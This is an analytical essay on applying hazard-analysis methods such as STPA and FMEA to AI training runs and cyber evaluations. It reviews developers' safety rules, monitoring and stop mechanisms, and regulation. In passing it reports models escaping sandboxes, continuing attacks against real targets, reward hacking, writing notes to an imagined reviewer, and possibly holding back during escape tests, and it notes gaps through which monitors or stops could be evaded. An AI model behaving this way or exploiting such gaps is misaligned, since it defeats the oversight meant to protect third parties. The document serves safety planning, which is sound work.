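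Their FMEA was broader than the traditional kind. It also covered software defects, errors at the interfaces between components, and security breaches, which brought it some way towards STPA. But FMEA still examines one cause at a time, so it is poorly suited to cases like the connected test environment, where several teams' reasonable decisions combine. The STPA also came first and had the same lead author, so its findings about the system may have helped the FMEA.

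Sulaman et al. report in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* that the first step of that earlier analysis identified 14 inadequate commands or events, with what they call a moderate level of effort. The later comparison was qualitative, and the researchers wanted to understand how the methods differ, not to show which one finds more.

Other comparisons favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares it with Functional Hazard Analysis, in which the analyst lists a system's functions and asks what would happen if each one failed. It concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems made of several interacting, software-heavy parts. Kim's slides on using STPA for subsea equipment summarise two more cases. Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything in its fault tree, plus additional hazards. Two people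 spent three months applying STPA to a US missile defence system that had already been through the standard analyses, and found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months while engineers fixed them.

The missile defence case shows that the standard analyses had missed many flaws, but not that STPA was the reason they were found. Two new people with three months to work might have found many of them by any method. To separate the effect of the method from that of the extra effort, another pair would have had to spend the same time on a second fault tree.

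Sulaman and colleagues had no part in developing STPA, but people who helped develop it were involved in two of the other pieces of evidence. John Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, also co-wrote the report on Google's pilot, and Leveson supervised the main thesis on flight testing. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but a team of beginners should expect to find less than experts do.

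#### Why a longer list may not be a better one

An entry means something different in each method. In the weekend test, an FMEA might have a single row for "the firewall lets traffic through". The STPA table has four entries for the same danger: the contractor leaves a default connection in place, opens one against the plan, closes one too late, or leaves a temporary one open. Counting entries would favor STPA by four to one even if both teams understood the danger equally well. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would match the entries on the two lists, then have experts judge how much the unmatched ones matter without knowing which method produced them.

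Even then, nobody would know what both methods had missed. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts work on the same system and check their lists against each other. Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of the total:

**estimated total = (hazards on list A × hazards on list B) ÷ hazards on both**

Suppose team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 24, and 16 are on both lists. Team B found 80% of A's hazards, so its 24 are presumably about 80% of all hazards, which gives a total of 30. Together the teams found 28, so they missed about two. If only 8 were on both lists, the estimate would rise to 60, and the teams would have missed 24. The true number is probably higher in either case, because some hazards are hard for anyone to spot, so both teams will tend to miss them.

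### Google's experience with outages

Google's reliability engineers, who work to prevent outages, have published some of the most detailed figures on how much work hazard analysis takes. Mylius cites a 2021 report by Tim Falzone and Thomas on the company's pilot, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Falzone and Thomas claim that finding the same defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

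A retrospective claim like this is weak evidence. The incidents had already happened, which makes it easier to notice a related defect and to believe that someone would have acted on it. The analysis would have prevented an incident only if an engineer had fixed the defect it found. Suppose it had produced 200 scenarios beforehand and the engineers had time to deal with 40. If they could not tell which were urgent, they would on average have dealt with fewer than one of the four that mattered (4 × 40/200 = 0.8). There is also no comparison with what the same two engineers could have found in five months of ordinary design review.

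An analysis done before anything has gone wrong is more convincing. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes an analysis of a planned Google Maps program. The program would read a list of current road closures, compare it with the previous list, and write any differences to the map's database. His colleagues had approved the design. But if the program failed to write a new closure, the next comparison would show no difference, and the closure would never reach the map. Google Maps could then direct drivers across the route of a parade. In STPA terms, the program had a wrong process model, because it treated the previous list as the state of the map.

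The first session lasted an hour and a half and exposed three problems. In all, five engineers spent about 27 hours, including fixes, and found seven design flaws in roughly a fifth of the control structure. The fixes took little work because nobody had built the program yet, so the engineers only had to rewrite the design document. Klein is an enthusiast who picked the example himself, but the design had already passed review. The other four fifths may not have had flaws at the same rate, since analysts tend to start where they expect trouble.

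*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Benjamin Treynor Sloss, USENIX, December 2024) describes a different kind of flaw. One of Google's programs reduced the computing quota of any internal service that consistently used less than its share. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it scheduled a cut to that service's quota. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received notice, and the cut caused a significant outage.

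The pending cut was not monitored, and the delay could not work as a safeguard without a message to a person. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that engineers often understand a system's feedback less well than its commands. An AI developer with little time could therefore check the feedback first. In the weekend test, for example, the on-call engineer never received the firewall log.

#### Hours and training

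*STPA for program management* (2025) describes another small exercise, in which two facilitators and a programme owner met for about an hour a week over four months to analyse how Google trains staff to use generative AI. The table compares this exercise with the other analyses for which the team's time is public.

| Analysis | Team and time | Outcome or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Google's road-closure program | Five engineers, about 27 hours in total | Seven design flaws, from a fifth of the structure |
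| Google's staff training | Three people, about 50 hours in total | Not exhaustive |
| Vehicles and robots in an aircraft factory | Eight people new to STPA, about 300 hours | Described in the STPA handbook |
| US missile defence | Two people for three months | Flaws that took six months to fix |
| Google's 2021 pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Defects linked to at least four major incidents |

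These figures mostly leave out the effort of learning the method. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that a two-day class on control structures was too short to teach people how much detail to include. A later three-day workshop on the whole method filled up within days, but only about half of the people who registered came, and most of the attendees never tried STPA on their own systems.

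Training everyone is therefore probably not worthwhile for an AI developer. One or two analysts who know the method well could visit each evaluation team and rely on its members for the technical details. Holthaus also found that engineers saw little connection between spacecraft accidents and their own software, and responded better to examples from Google. An AI developer could use one of its past evaluations as an example.

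### Flight testing: hazard analysis of a test

The systems in these studies are mostly products that people would use for years. A dangerous-capability evaluation is more like a test flight, in which a crew deliberately flies an aircraft in conditions nobody has tried before.

Flight testers usually write a test hazard sheet for each hazard. The sheet states what could happen and why, what the team will do to prevent it, and what the crew will do if it happens anyway. Someone with authority then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A sheet for the weekend test might look like this.

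| Entry | Weekend cyber evaluation |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model can act on systems outside the test network. |
| Causes | An update route is open, or a temporary connection stays open. |
| Effects | An uninvolved company loses data or the use of its systems. |
| Precautions | Try every route before the start, and send the firewall log to the monitor. |
| Response | The monitor stops the run. The evaluation lead contacts the affected company. |
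| Remaining risk | Severe but unlikely, if the automatic stop has passed its rehearsal. |

The sheet is short enough for everyone to read before the test, and filling it in makes the team decide how to respond while there is still time to think. But it doesn't help the team discover hazards that nobody has thought of. Testers often fill in their sheets by gathering experts or adapting sheets from a similar programme, so the result depends on who attends and how similar the programme really was. An old judgement can also stay in force after the conditions that justified it have changed, as with AISI's decision on internet access, which was made when models were weaker. When a Gulfstream business jet crashed on a test flight in 2011, killing all four people on board, US investigators listed the company's failure to identify all the potential hazards as a contributing factor.

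Montes, a US Air Force officer with flight-test training, tried to improve this search in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (2016). He added a test stage, between design and use in the field, to Leveson's model of how organisations control safety. He also gave analysts more guidance on human controllers and the organisational influences on them. He then applied STPA to an Air Force product test, compared the results with those of traditional test-safety planning, and surveyed test professionals about the method's usefulness. A survey can show whether testers are willing to use the method, but accident records would be better evidence of whether it makes tests safer.

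Montes distinguishes hazards that the testing process creates from hazards in the product's design and intended use. AI evaluators need the same distinction. An open connection in a test network is a hazard of the test, and the test team can close it. Mythos 5's tendency to keep attacking after seeing evidence that a target was real is a hazard of the model, and will remain when customers use it. If the team records only how it secured the network, the people deciding on release may never learn about the model's behaviour. A team could use STPA to find the hazards, write a sheet for each, and add a line listing who else needs to know about it.

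### Carrying STPA over to AI systems

Unlike a test aircraft, which doesn't learn from its flights, an AI model keeps changing during training. Rismani and colleagues chose three AI systems that differ in how they learn and in how much people supervise them. One warns of infection in premature babies and leaves the final decision to a doctor. Another sets insulin doses without waiting for a person. The third is a set of image generators that artists use as tools.

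The later steps of STPA needed little change. The four questions about each command still worked, although the answers often depended more on the social setting than on timing or order. Working back from unsafe commands to their causes was also effective. The table lists the other changes, which the researchers wrote up as a guideline called PHASE.

| Part of the analysis | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
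| Losses | Include harms such as lost privacy, creativity or diversity. | People disagree about which harms from AI matter. |
| System boundary | Draw it around development and use, not around the model. | Developers control the data and design, but not what the model learns. |
| Control structure | Let a component be a controller in one setting and under control in another. | A doctor can ignore a warning that is advisory, but not one that the hospital requires her to follow. |
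| Loss scenarios | Add changes in what the system can do. | Retraining or wider use can outpace the safeguards. |

The change to the control structure affects how an analyst should draw an AI reviewer. A reviewer that labels training transcripts is formally just a source of feedback for the engineer who decides whether the run continues. But if the engineer has 400 transcripts to approve by nine o'clock and always accepts the labels, the reviewer is in effect making the decision. The analyst should then draw it as a controller and ask how its decisions could be unsafe.

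Rismani and colleagues say that traditional STPA does not typically consider evolving capabilities, because analysts have applied it to systems whose capabilities are fixed. This somewhat understates the original method, since Leveson and Thomas call for assessing every planned change. But a model can gain a capability during training that nobody planned, so a developer also needs tests at set intervals to check whether the analysis's assumptions still hold.

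The study shows that STPA can be applied to AI, but not that it works better than the alternatives. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and nobody tried a second method on the same systems. The researchers argue that an accuracy audit of the warning model alone would miss the danger of a doctor misreading its alarm. They are probably right, but a HAZOP team that included a doctor might well have identified this danger.

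None of the three systems was an agent, either. The researchers also warn that a diagram of commands and feedback represents joint decisions and social influence poorly. In a research team that settles many questions in conversation, the analyst may draw a clear line of command where none exists. Gathering the information also took time. For the insulin program alone, the lead author met with two researchers every month for eight months.

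### Using language models to save time

Klein describes STPA as a "question-prompting engine" for a discussion between people, and a language model can ask and answer many of the same questions. Mylius points out that any systematic method would have this advantage, so it is not a reason to prefer STPA to HAZOP.

Whether the model saves time depends on how long people need to check its work. Carlucci and colleagues used a model to generate about 250 loss scenarios for a structure with seven commands. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 21 hours, nearly as long as the 27 hours Google's engineers spent on their whole analysis, including fixes.

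A reviewer can find wrong scenarios by reading the model's list, but can't tell from it which hazards are missing. To measure these omissions, a developer could give the model the plans for a past test that went wrong, without the outcome, and check whether its list includes what happened. The case must be too recent for the model to have read about it in training. Human analysts should list hazards from the same plans for comparison. The model can be useful without being better than they are, but it adds very little if its list omits the same hazards as theirs.

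### Whether a heavy process crowds out the worst risks

Mylius acknowledges the objection that a thorough process could slow a developer down and distract it from the most significant risks. Some of STPA's supporters at Google partly agree. Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer there, calls the approach taught at MIT absolutist because it expects designers to resolve every problem they find. He thinks this approach is right for a nuclear plant but doesn't work for commercial software. Google's teams usually stop after completing about a fifth of an analysis, often because they have already found so much to fix.

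A 2014 message to a system-safety mailing list, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, raises a different objection. It accepts that traditional FMEA and fault trees miss some hazards, but argues that engineers could do much better by improving the methods they know, without learning an entire model of how organisations behave. An obvious improvement would be a reliable way to check whether a finished FMEA is adequate. The collision avoidance study somewhat supports this view, since a broadened FMEA did about as well as STPA.

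Mylius replies that STPA lets a company set priorities. The team still needs a detailed control structure, but it can then analyze only the unsafe commands that lead to the losses it cares about most. It can reuse much of the structure for other models and threats, so later analyses take less work. He also argues that the effort should be proportional to the possible harm, and that faults become much more expensive to fix the later a developer finds them.

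Setting priorities this way works only if the company already knows where its worst risks are. Anthropic's security effort in the spring of 2026 overlooked the evaluations that contractors were running, and an STPA confined to the theft of weights would have missed them too. Skipping the analysis would not have helped either, so the objection is to spending the same effort on everything.

A developer can avoid both problems by first going quickly over the whole control structure, asking only who can stop each process and what information reaches them, and then analysing in full the few commands where the answers are worrying. For a test that lasts 62 hours, an analysis that takes about 27 hours, as Google's did, is much easier to justify than one that takes 300, as the aircraft factory's did.

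### Whether to give hazards probabilities

A team with more hazards than it can deal with has to rank them, and FMEA does this with numerical scores. Sulaman and colleagues scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability, then multiplied the scores to get a "risk priority number" of up to 125. This number is less precise than it looks, because their likelihood scale runs from 0.01% to 50%, and a 5,000-fold difference in probability therefore changes the number only fivefold.

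Their detectability scale, as they describe it, also reverses the normal FMEA scoring, which gives higher scores to causes that are harder to detect. A cause that existing controls will very probably detect scores 5, and one they will very probably miss scores 1. If two failures each score 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, the one the controls would catch gets 50 and the one they would miss gets 10, so an engineer who starts with the highest numbers will leave the undetected failure until last. The reversal may only be a slip in the description, but nobody would spot it from the final numbers.

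Klein's team at Google doesn't use probabilities, because accurate ones require many samples. It ranks each loss scenario by the number of ways it can occur and, more importantly, by the cost of preventing it. Engineers can usually estimate the cost. The count is less reliable, because it depends on how finely the analyst divides the causes, and one common cause can matter more than ten rare ones.

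The case against using probabilities is strongest for loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues declined to quantify this risk, partly because there are no catastrophic cases to count. Mylius likewise warns that quantitative approaches can fail for events without historical precedent.

A quantitative risk modeller could reply that developers cannot avoid judging likelihood. A company that spends more on its firewall than on its handovers has already made such a judgement, and others could challenge it if the company wrote it down as a range of probabilities. The modeller could add that developers can measure many of the steps leading to a catastrophe, even if they cannot measure the likelihood of the catastrophe itself. For example, they can test how often engineers miss a planted problem or how often the automatic stop fails.

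If the automatic stop works in all of 60 rehearsals, the developer can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 5%, because a stop that failed 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 successful rehearsals. Even those would provide little evidence about whether the stop would work on a model that was trying to interfere with it.

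Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives a much smaller figure, but that figure is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and in Anthropic's incidents one false belief undermined several of them. A planner can more safely use each rate to set a requirement for that safeguard, such as 60 successful rehearsals of the stop before the run may start. The planner can do this without claiming to know the probability of the disaster the safeguard is meant to prevent.

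## What developers and regulators require before a run starts

A planner who has found a test's hazards still has to get the developer to act on them. Written rules can settle some of that in advance, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published new ones after the incidents of summer 2026. A rule is evidence of what a company has told its staff or partners to do, which may differ from what they do.

A rule can require a structured search for hazards, in which someone goes through every command or component and asks how it could cause harm, or it can require an argument that the hazards on an existing list are under control. Such an argument does not address hazards missing from the list.

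### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent escaped from one of its training environments. OpenAI wants developers to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for frontier training as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

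卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes a case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Somebody else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
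4. During the run, an urgent alert that nobody acknowledges within a set time pauses the run automatically.
5. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, staff carry out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

Because each leader has a veto, one unconvinced leader can block a run. This addresses a problem in Mylius's shutdown scenario, where security staff needed the consent of people who wanted the research finished. OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to be held accountable in their performance appraisals for its safety case and any incident. But the leaders with vetoes all read the same document, so if the training team has left out a network route, three vetoes give little more protection than one.

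The dissent report comes closest to a search for new hazards. But the dissenter starts from a finished case and may check its argument instead of looking for what it omits, much as a code reviewer can be anchored by the explanation that comes with the code. A developer could reduce this risk with little extra work by giving the dissenter a diagram of the run first, and the case only after she has written her own list of hazards.

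OpenAI also asks for searches of two important parts of the system. Staff must keep attacking the sandbox to find its flaws, and use AI agents to find training tasks that a model could cheat on. The monitoring requirement is narrower, since it asks for monitors that reliably catch known types of misbehaviour. In 卜's account, no step has anyone go through the commands that people and programs give during a run and ask how each could be unsafe. The guidelines, as described in that account, require an argument supported by searches of particular parts of the system.

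The automatic pause applies only when nobody responds to an alert, so it would not have stopped the run of 20 September, when a person acknowledged the alert promptly. OpenAI's earlier 30-minute rule fits that case better, but it relies on staff to act. A stricter version would combine the two by automatically pausing the run after 30 minutes unless a named person has recorded why it is safe to continue.

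Under OpenAI's safety guidelines for frontier AI training, staff should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or scoring other models, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. That would help a team that takes over the data months later without knowing the model was misaligned. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them and expected to revise them.

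### The 35-second stop

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company protects a model from training to release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI distinguishes research, internal use and public release, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it thinks alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm.

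It gives three reasons for strict controls at this stage. The models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than any customer would (in one case, 10,000 agents worked on one mathematics problem), and training involves huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually. All three would belong near the start of a hazard analysis.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection. It isolates them with a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer underneath, and a boundary around the whole cluster. It also monitors all use of frontier models in research. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it pages the security team and the work stops automatically. In principle, this closes the gap that left the July evaluations unmonitored. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring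 takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system of the same name that stops a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains that a training run or evaluation has to keep sending requests to OpenAI's servers to generate the model's next output. When a monitor decides that a job must stop, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the servers refuse the job's next request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the servers cache permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

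This design avoids two faults that came up in the weekend test. The stop does not depend on a researcher remembering to build one into her program. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers, so a missing signal stops the jobs instead of being mistaken for a sign of safety. Control Room already covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others.

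The 35 seconds are only the last term in the timing condition, execution. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up worrying activity, and then gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Under those limits, an ambiguous case could take:

**30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds = just over an hour**

Execution would take 35 seconds, about 1% of the hour, so cutting it to zero would hardly shorten the total. The hour is twice the 30 minutes that the model in the weekend test took to do harm.

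The automatic stop matters far more, because nobody has to decide to end the run. If monitors detected a breach within 15 minutes, as they did on 20 September, the run would end in under 16 minutes, compared with up to 168 minutes that day. That run was also supposed to stop automatically, so the 16-minute figure is worth relying on only after the stop has been rehearsed on real training systems.

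An analyst who drew up a table of unsafe commands would have two more questions for OpenAI, which a target of 35 seconds would not prompt. Could a program that the model has already started on some machine keep running after Control Room cuts off the model's output? And if the scheduler restarts a stopped job under a new identification number, do the servers recognise it? OpenAI may well have dealt with both.

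According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's disclosure policy is to investigate any failed safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and any employee can propose an incident for publication. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, settles disagreements. Near misses should also prompt a review of the hazard analysis.

### Anthropic's rules for tests and training tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows internally. Anthropic's own incidents had happened in tests run by outside organisations.

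- The test runs in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself. Tests that need the internet require a separate discussion with Anthropic.
- Before the test, the partner has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The partner confirms that the task is solvable.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
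- A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.

Each item addresses a known cause of the summer's incidents, at Anthropic or elsewhere, so the list is strong on hazards that have already occurred. The attempted escape can also reveal a hole that nobody had thought of. But it tests only the sandbox, and it depends on the model making an honest effort. If the model holds back, the testers will get a reassuring result even if the sandbox has holes.

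Anthropic writes that the closed network's configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins", but doesn't say who should verify it. Following this rule would have prevented the July incidents. The contracts or working instructions may assign the check to somebody. If they don't, Anthropic and a contractor could repeat the misunderstanding that left Irregular's test network open, while both believe they are following the rule. A planner would name one person to test the connection and another, at the other organisation, who has to see the result before the evaluation starts.

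Anthropic's rules for training tasks have a longer history. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code, and resumed from a copy saved before this started. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks with their tools and scoring) faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, the same kind of error as Google's. In April, it froze all changes to these environments for about a month.

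During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in another run. This process is the closest thing to a structured hazard search in either company's published rules. It resembles FMEA and, like FMEA, is less suited to finding problems that arise when a sound environment is combined with a particular monitor or shift pattern.

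An experiment suggests that the effort is worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations of the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several public Claude models. The 80 environments were chosen for their faults, so the experiment shows what training on many faulty environments can do, but it doesn't measure the effect of the few that screening misses.

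Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. This is a sensible response to alert fatigue, but it adds work for reviewers who were already falling behind.

### Arguments from a list of threats

The companies' general safety policies sit above these working rules, and most of them start from a list of risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) takes a named threat, such as sabotage by the model, and presents claims and evidence about how likely current models are to carry it out. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic writes that it "works to identify a wide spectrum" of potential risks. For catastrophic risks, it has set capability thresholds that trigger particular safeguards.

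In August, Anthropic concluded from this kind of analysis that developers would not have to pause work on the most capable models if they followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had just paused some of its own training. Anthropic's conclusion holds only if its threat models include every serious route to harm, which is doubtful because its spring security effort missed third-party evaluations. An independent team that drew up its own list of routes and compared it with Anthropic's would provide better evidence of completeness than a longer report.

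Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the law take the same approach, requiring developers to test their models for "a defined set of catastrophic risks", show how they have reduced them, and answer to a government agency. With a fixed list, outsiders can check each item, and a company can't leave out the inconvenient ones. But an update route that somebody forgot to close would not be on the list, because the list covers risks from the model and the route is part of the test.

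OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. But someone has to run the dangerous test to learn whether a model has reached that level, and if the strict safeguards begin only after the result, the test takes place without them. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, and OpenAI determined only on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. A developer can avoid this problem by running each test under the safeguards required for the next threshold.

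These policies are also easy to change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time, so the company is ultimately asking readers to trust it.

*All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's rule that its internal councils review a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. This review also comes after the test. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), AISI researchers offered developers a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious damage in cyberspace. A developer can no longer make that argument if its model can take over AISI's hardest simulated network. It has to argue instead that the model is adequately contained and monitored, and hazards of the set-up matter most to that argument.

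### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models against them and reduce the risk. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and the state gains powers to check their claims. The law doesn't require STPA, HAZOP or any other structured search for hazards, so a company could comply by describing a list of threats.

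SB 53 partly covers training. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing a model as well as from releasing it, and companies must describe how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. However, the required review of safeguards is part of deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the law does not require a document before a training run starts.

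OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to models that the company has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. It may or may not cover a weekend cyber test of an unreleased model. OpenAI's most detailed requirements for training are in its separate voluntary guidelines, which the company can withdraw more easily. Anthropic also keeps its compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its voluntary policy.

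Once a company makes a promise in its framework, though, the law can hold it to that promise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. If such complaints succeed, they will make companies keep their promises, but may also lead them to promise less. Ziosi and colleagues note that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be. When it does, the state could ask companies to explain how they look for hazards that are not on their lists.

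The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more on this point. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must list the systemic risks its model might pose, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents, and decide which ones apply. It must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must then develop scenarios for each identified risk.

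This structured process resembles the first step of STPA. The Code does not prescribe anything like STPA's middle steps, which model the control structure and tabulate unsafe commands. A signatory could produce its scenarios through an STPA or a workshop.

Signatories to the Code also assess risk throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at chosen points during development. But the Code treats training mainly as a time to examine the model. A company could write a scenario in which a model escapes during an evaluation and classify it as loss of control, yet no provision requires the company to analyse the evaluation as an operation with its own network, staff and shifts.

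### The rules set against the three weak places

The table lists the rules for each of the three weak places. "None described" means the published accounts contain no such rule, though the company may have one in an internal document.

| Rules | Monitoring coverage | Checks on judgement | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guidelines for training | High-recall monitors for known misbehaviour; a pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert | Dissent report; individual vetoes | Staff can trace later uses of a misaligned model. Shift changes: none described. |
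| OpenAI's November account | All frontier models in research | Automatic stop if a model reaches the internet | Safety review between stages. Shift changes: none described. |
| Anthropic's rules for testers | Reasoning, actions and network traffic, in real time | The monitor ends the exercise without waiting for a person. | A written scope. Person who confirms the closed network: none described. |
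| Anthropic's review of training environments | Automated review before and during runs | Stricter criteria for dismissing a warning | New certification before a repaired environment returns |
| SB 53 | No specific duty | Companies describe their governance and use of outside assessors. | No specific duty |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk assessment throughout the model's life | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Companies allocate responsibility for risks. Transfers of it: no specific duty. |

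Handovers get the least attention, as they did in the incident reports. A developer may have excellent instructions for shift changes, since few people would think to publish them. But poor communication between teams contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's published remedies are mostly better detection and faster stopping.

A planner can fill the gap without waiting for a new rule by adding a claim to the safety case that someone who knows the current state of the run is always on watch, with the handover notes as evidence. The dissenter would then have a specific claim to challenge.

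### Should a safety case decide whether a run goes ahead?

All of this assumes that a written case is a good way to decide whether a run may continue. Supporters point to other industries where engineers must make such a case before operating something dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share them, and consider using them to judge compliance with future regulation. There is also a competitive reason. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's view that a developer who holds back alone may lose ground to rivals. Under common rules, every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing an agreed threshold. OpenAI has not specified where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

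The sharpest criticism comes from *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Westover has two main objections to requiring a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and to halt development if it can't.

The first objection to a safety check before release is that it comes too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves can also steal a company's algorithms even if it never deploys a dangerous model. OpenAI's training guidelines partly meet this objection because they place the check before a run continues. But a perfectly contained run can still produce methods worth stealing, and a safety case for one run doesn't cover how fast the company should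 be moving.

Westover's second complaint, which applies fully to training, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. The people deciding will therefore rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let the work continue. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". He adds that vague standards leave room for favouritism between companies.

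OpenAI's experience supports him to some extent. The run of 20 September went ahead with a safety case that rested on a false assumption about internet access. Nobody has shown that pressure played a part, and an honest mistake would explain the error just as well. An honest mistake would still be a concern, because the review before a run has to catch those too.

Defenders can fairly reply that the written case made the mistake easy to identify. The company had stated what it was relying on, so people could see afterwards which claim had failed, and under the new guidelines such a failure is a reason to pause every run that depends on the same claim. Mylius's answer to Greenblatt, that a company without a case still judges its risks but less carefully, also applies here. Defenders can add that OpenAI does not claim to have reached the standard of aviation. But a "north star" is a goal to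 work towards, while the decision to start a run needs a yes or no on a particular day. A company that uses an unfinished method to make that decision needs a rule for doubtful cases, and the individual veto is a reasonable one, provided that leaders sometimes use it.

While the science of risk assessment matures, Westover wants limits that don't depend on it, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research, or a cap on the computing power that companies spend on such research. An inspector could check these limits far more easily than a safety case. He concedes that pausing for too long has drawbacks, including delayed benefits and the chance that an adversary develops the technology first. His proposals would control the speed of development, but they don't include precautions for individual runs, such as closing a network connection. A developer who accepted all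 of them would still need a hazard analysis for any remaining training and testing.

One of his lesser points deserves more attention from evaluators. If bad behaviour in a test can block a release, a company has a reason not to run the tests in which models are most likely to behave badly. He gives cyber evaluations as an example. A gate could therefore lead to fewer hazardous tests, but leave everyone less informed. The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the developer decide which tests a case must include.

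Criticism also comes from safety-case specialists at the University of York's centre for safe AI systems. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call for a rethink of the foundations of frontier AI safety cases. They define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Training fits that definition badly because the system keeps changing. OpenAI's plan for invalidated cases helps when somebody discovers a new flaw, but gradual learning can invalidate a case without anyone noticing. A case for a six-week run therefore needs dates on which staff retest its assumptions, for example whenever they keep a long-term copy of the weights.

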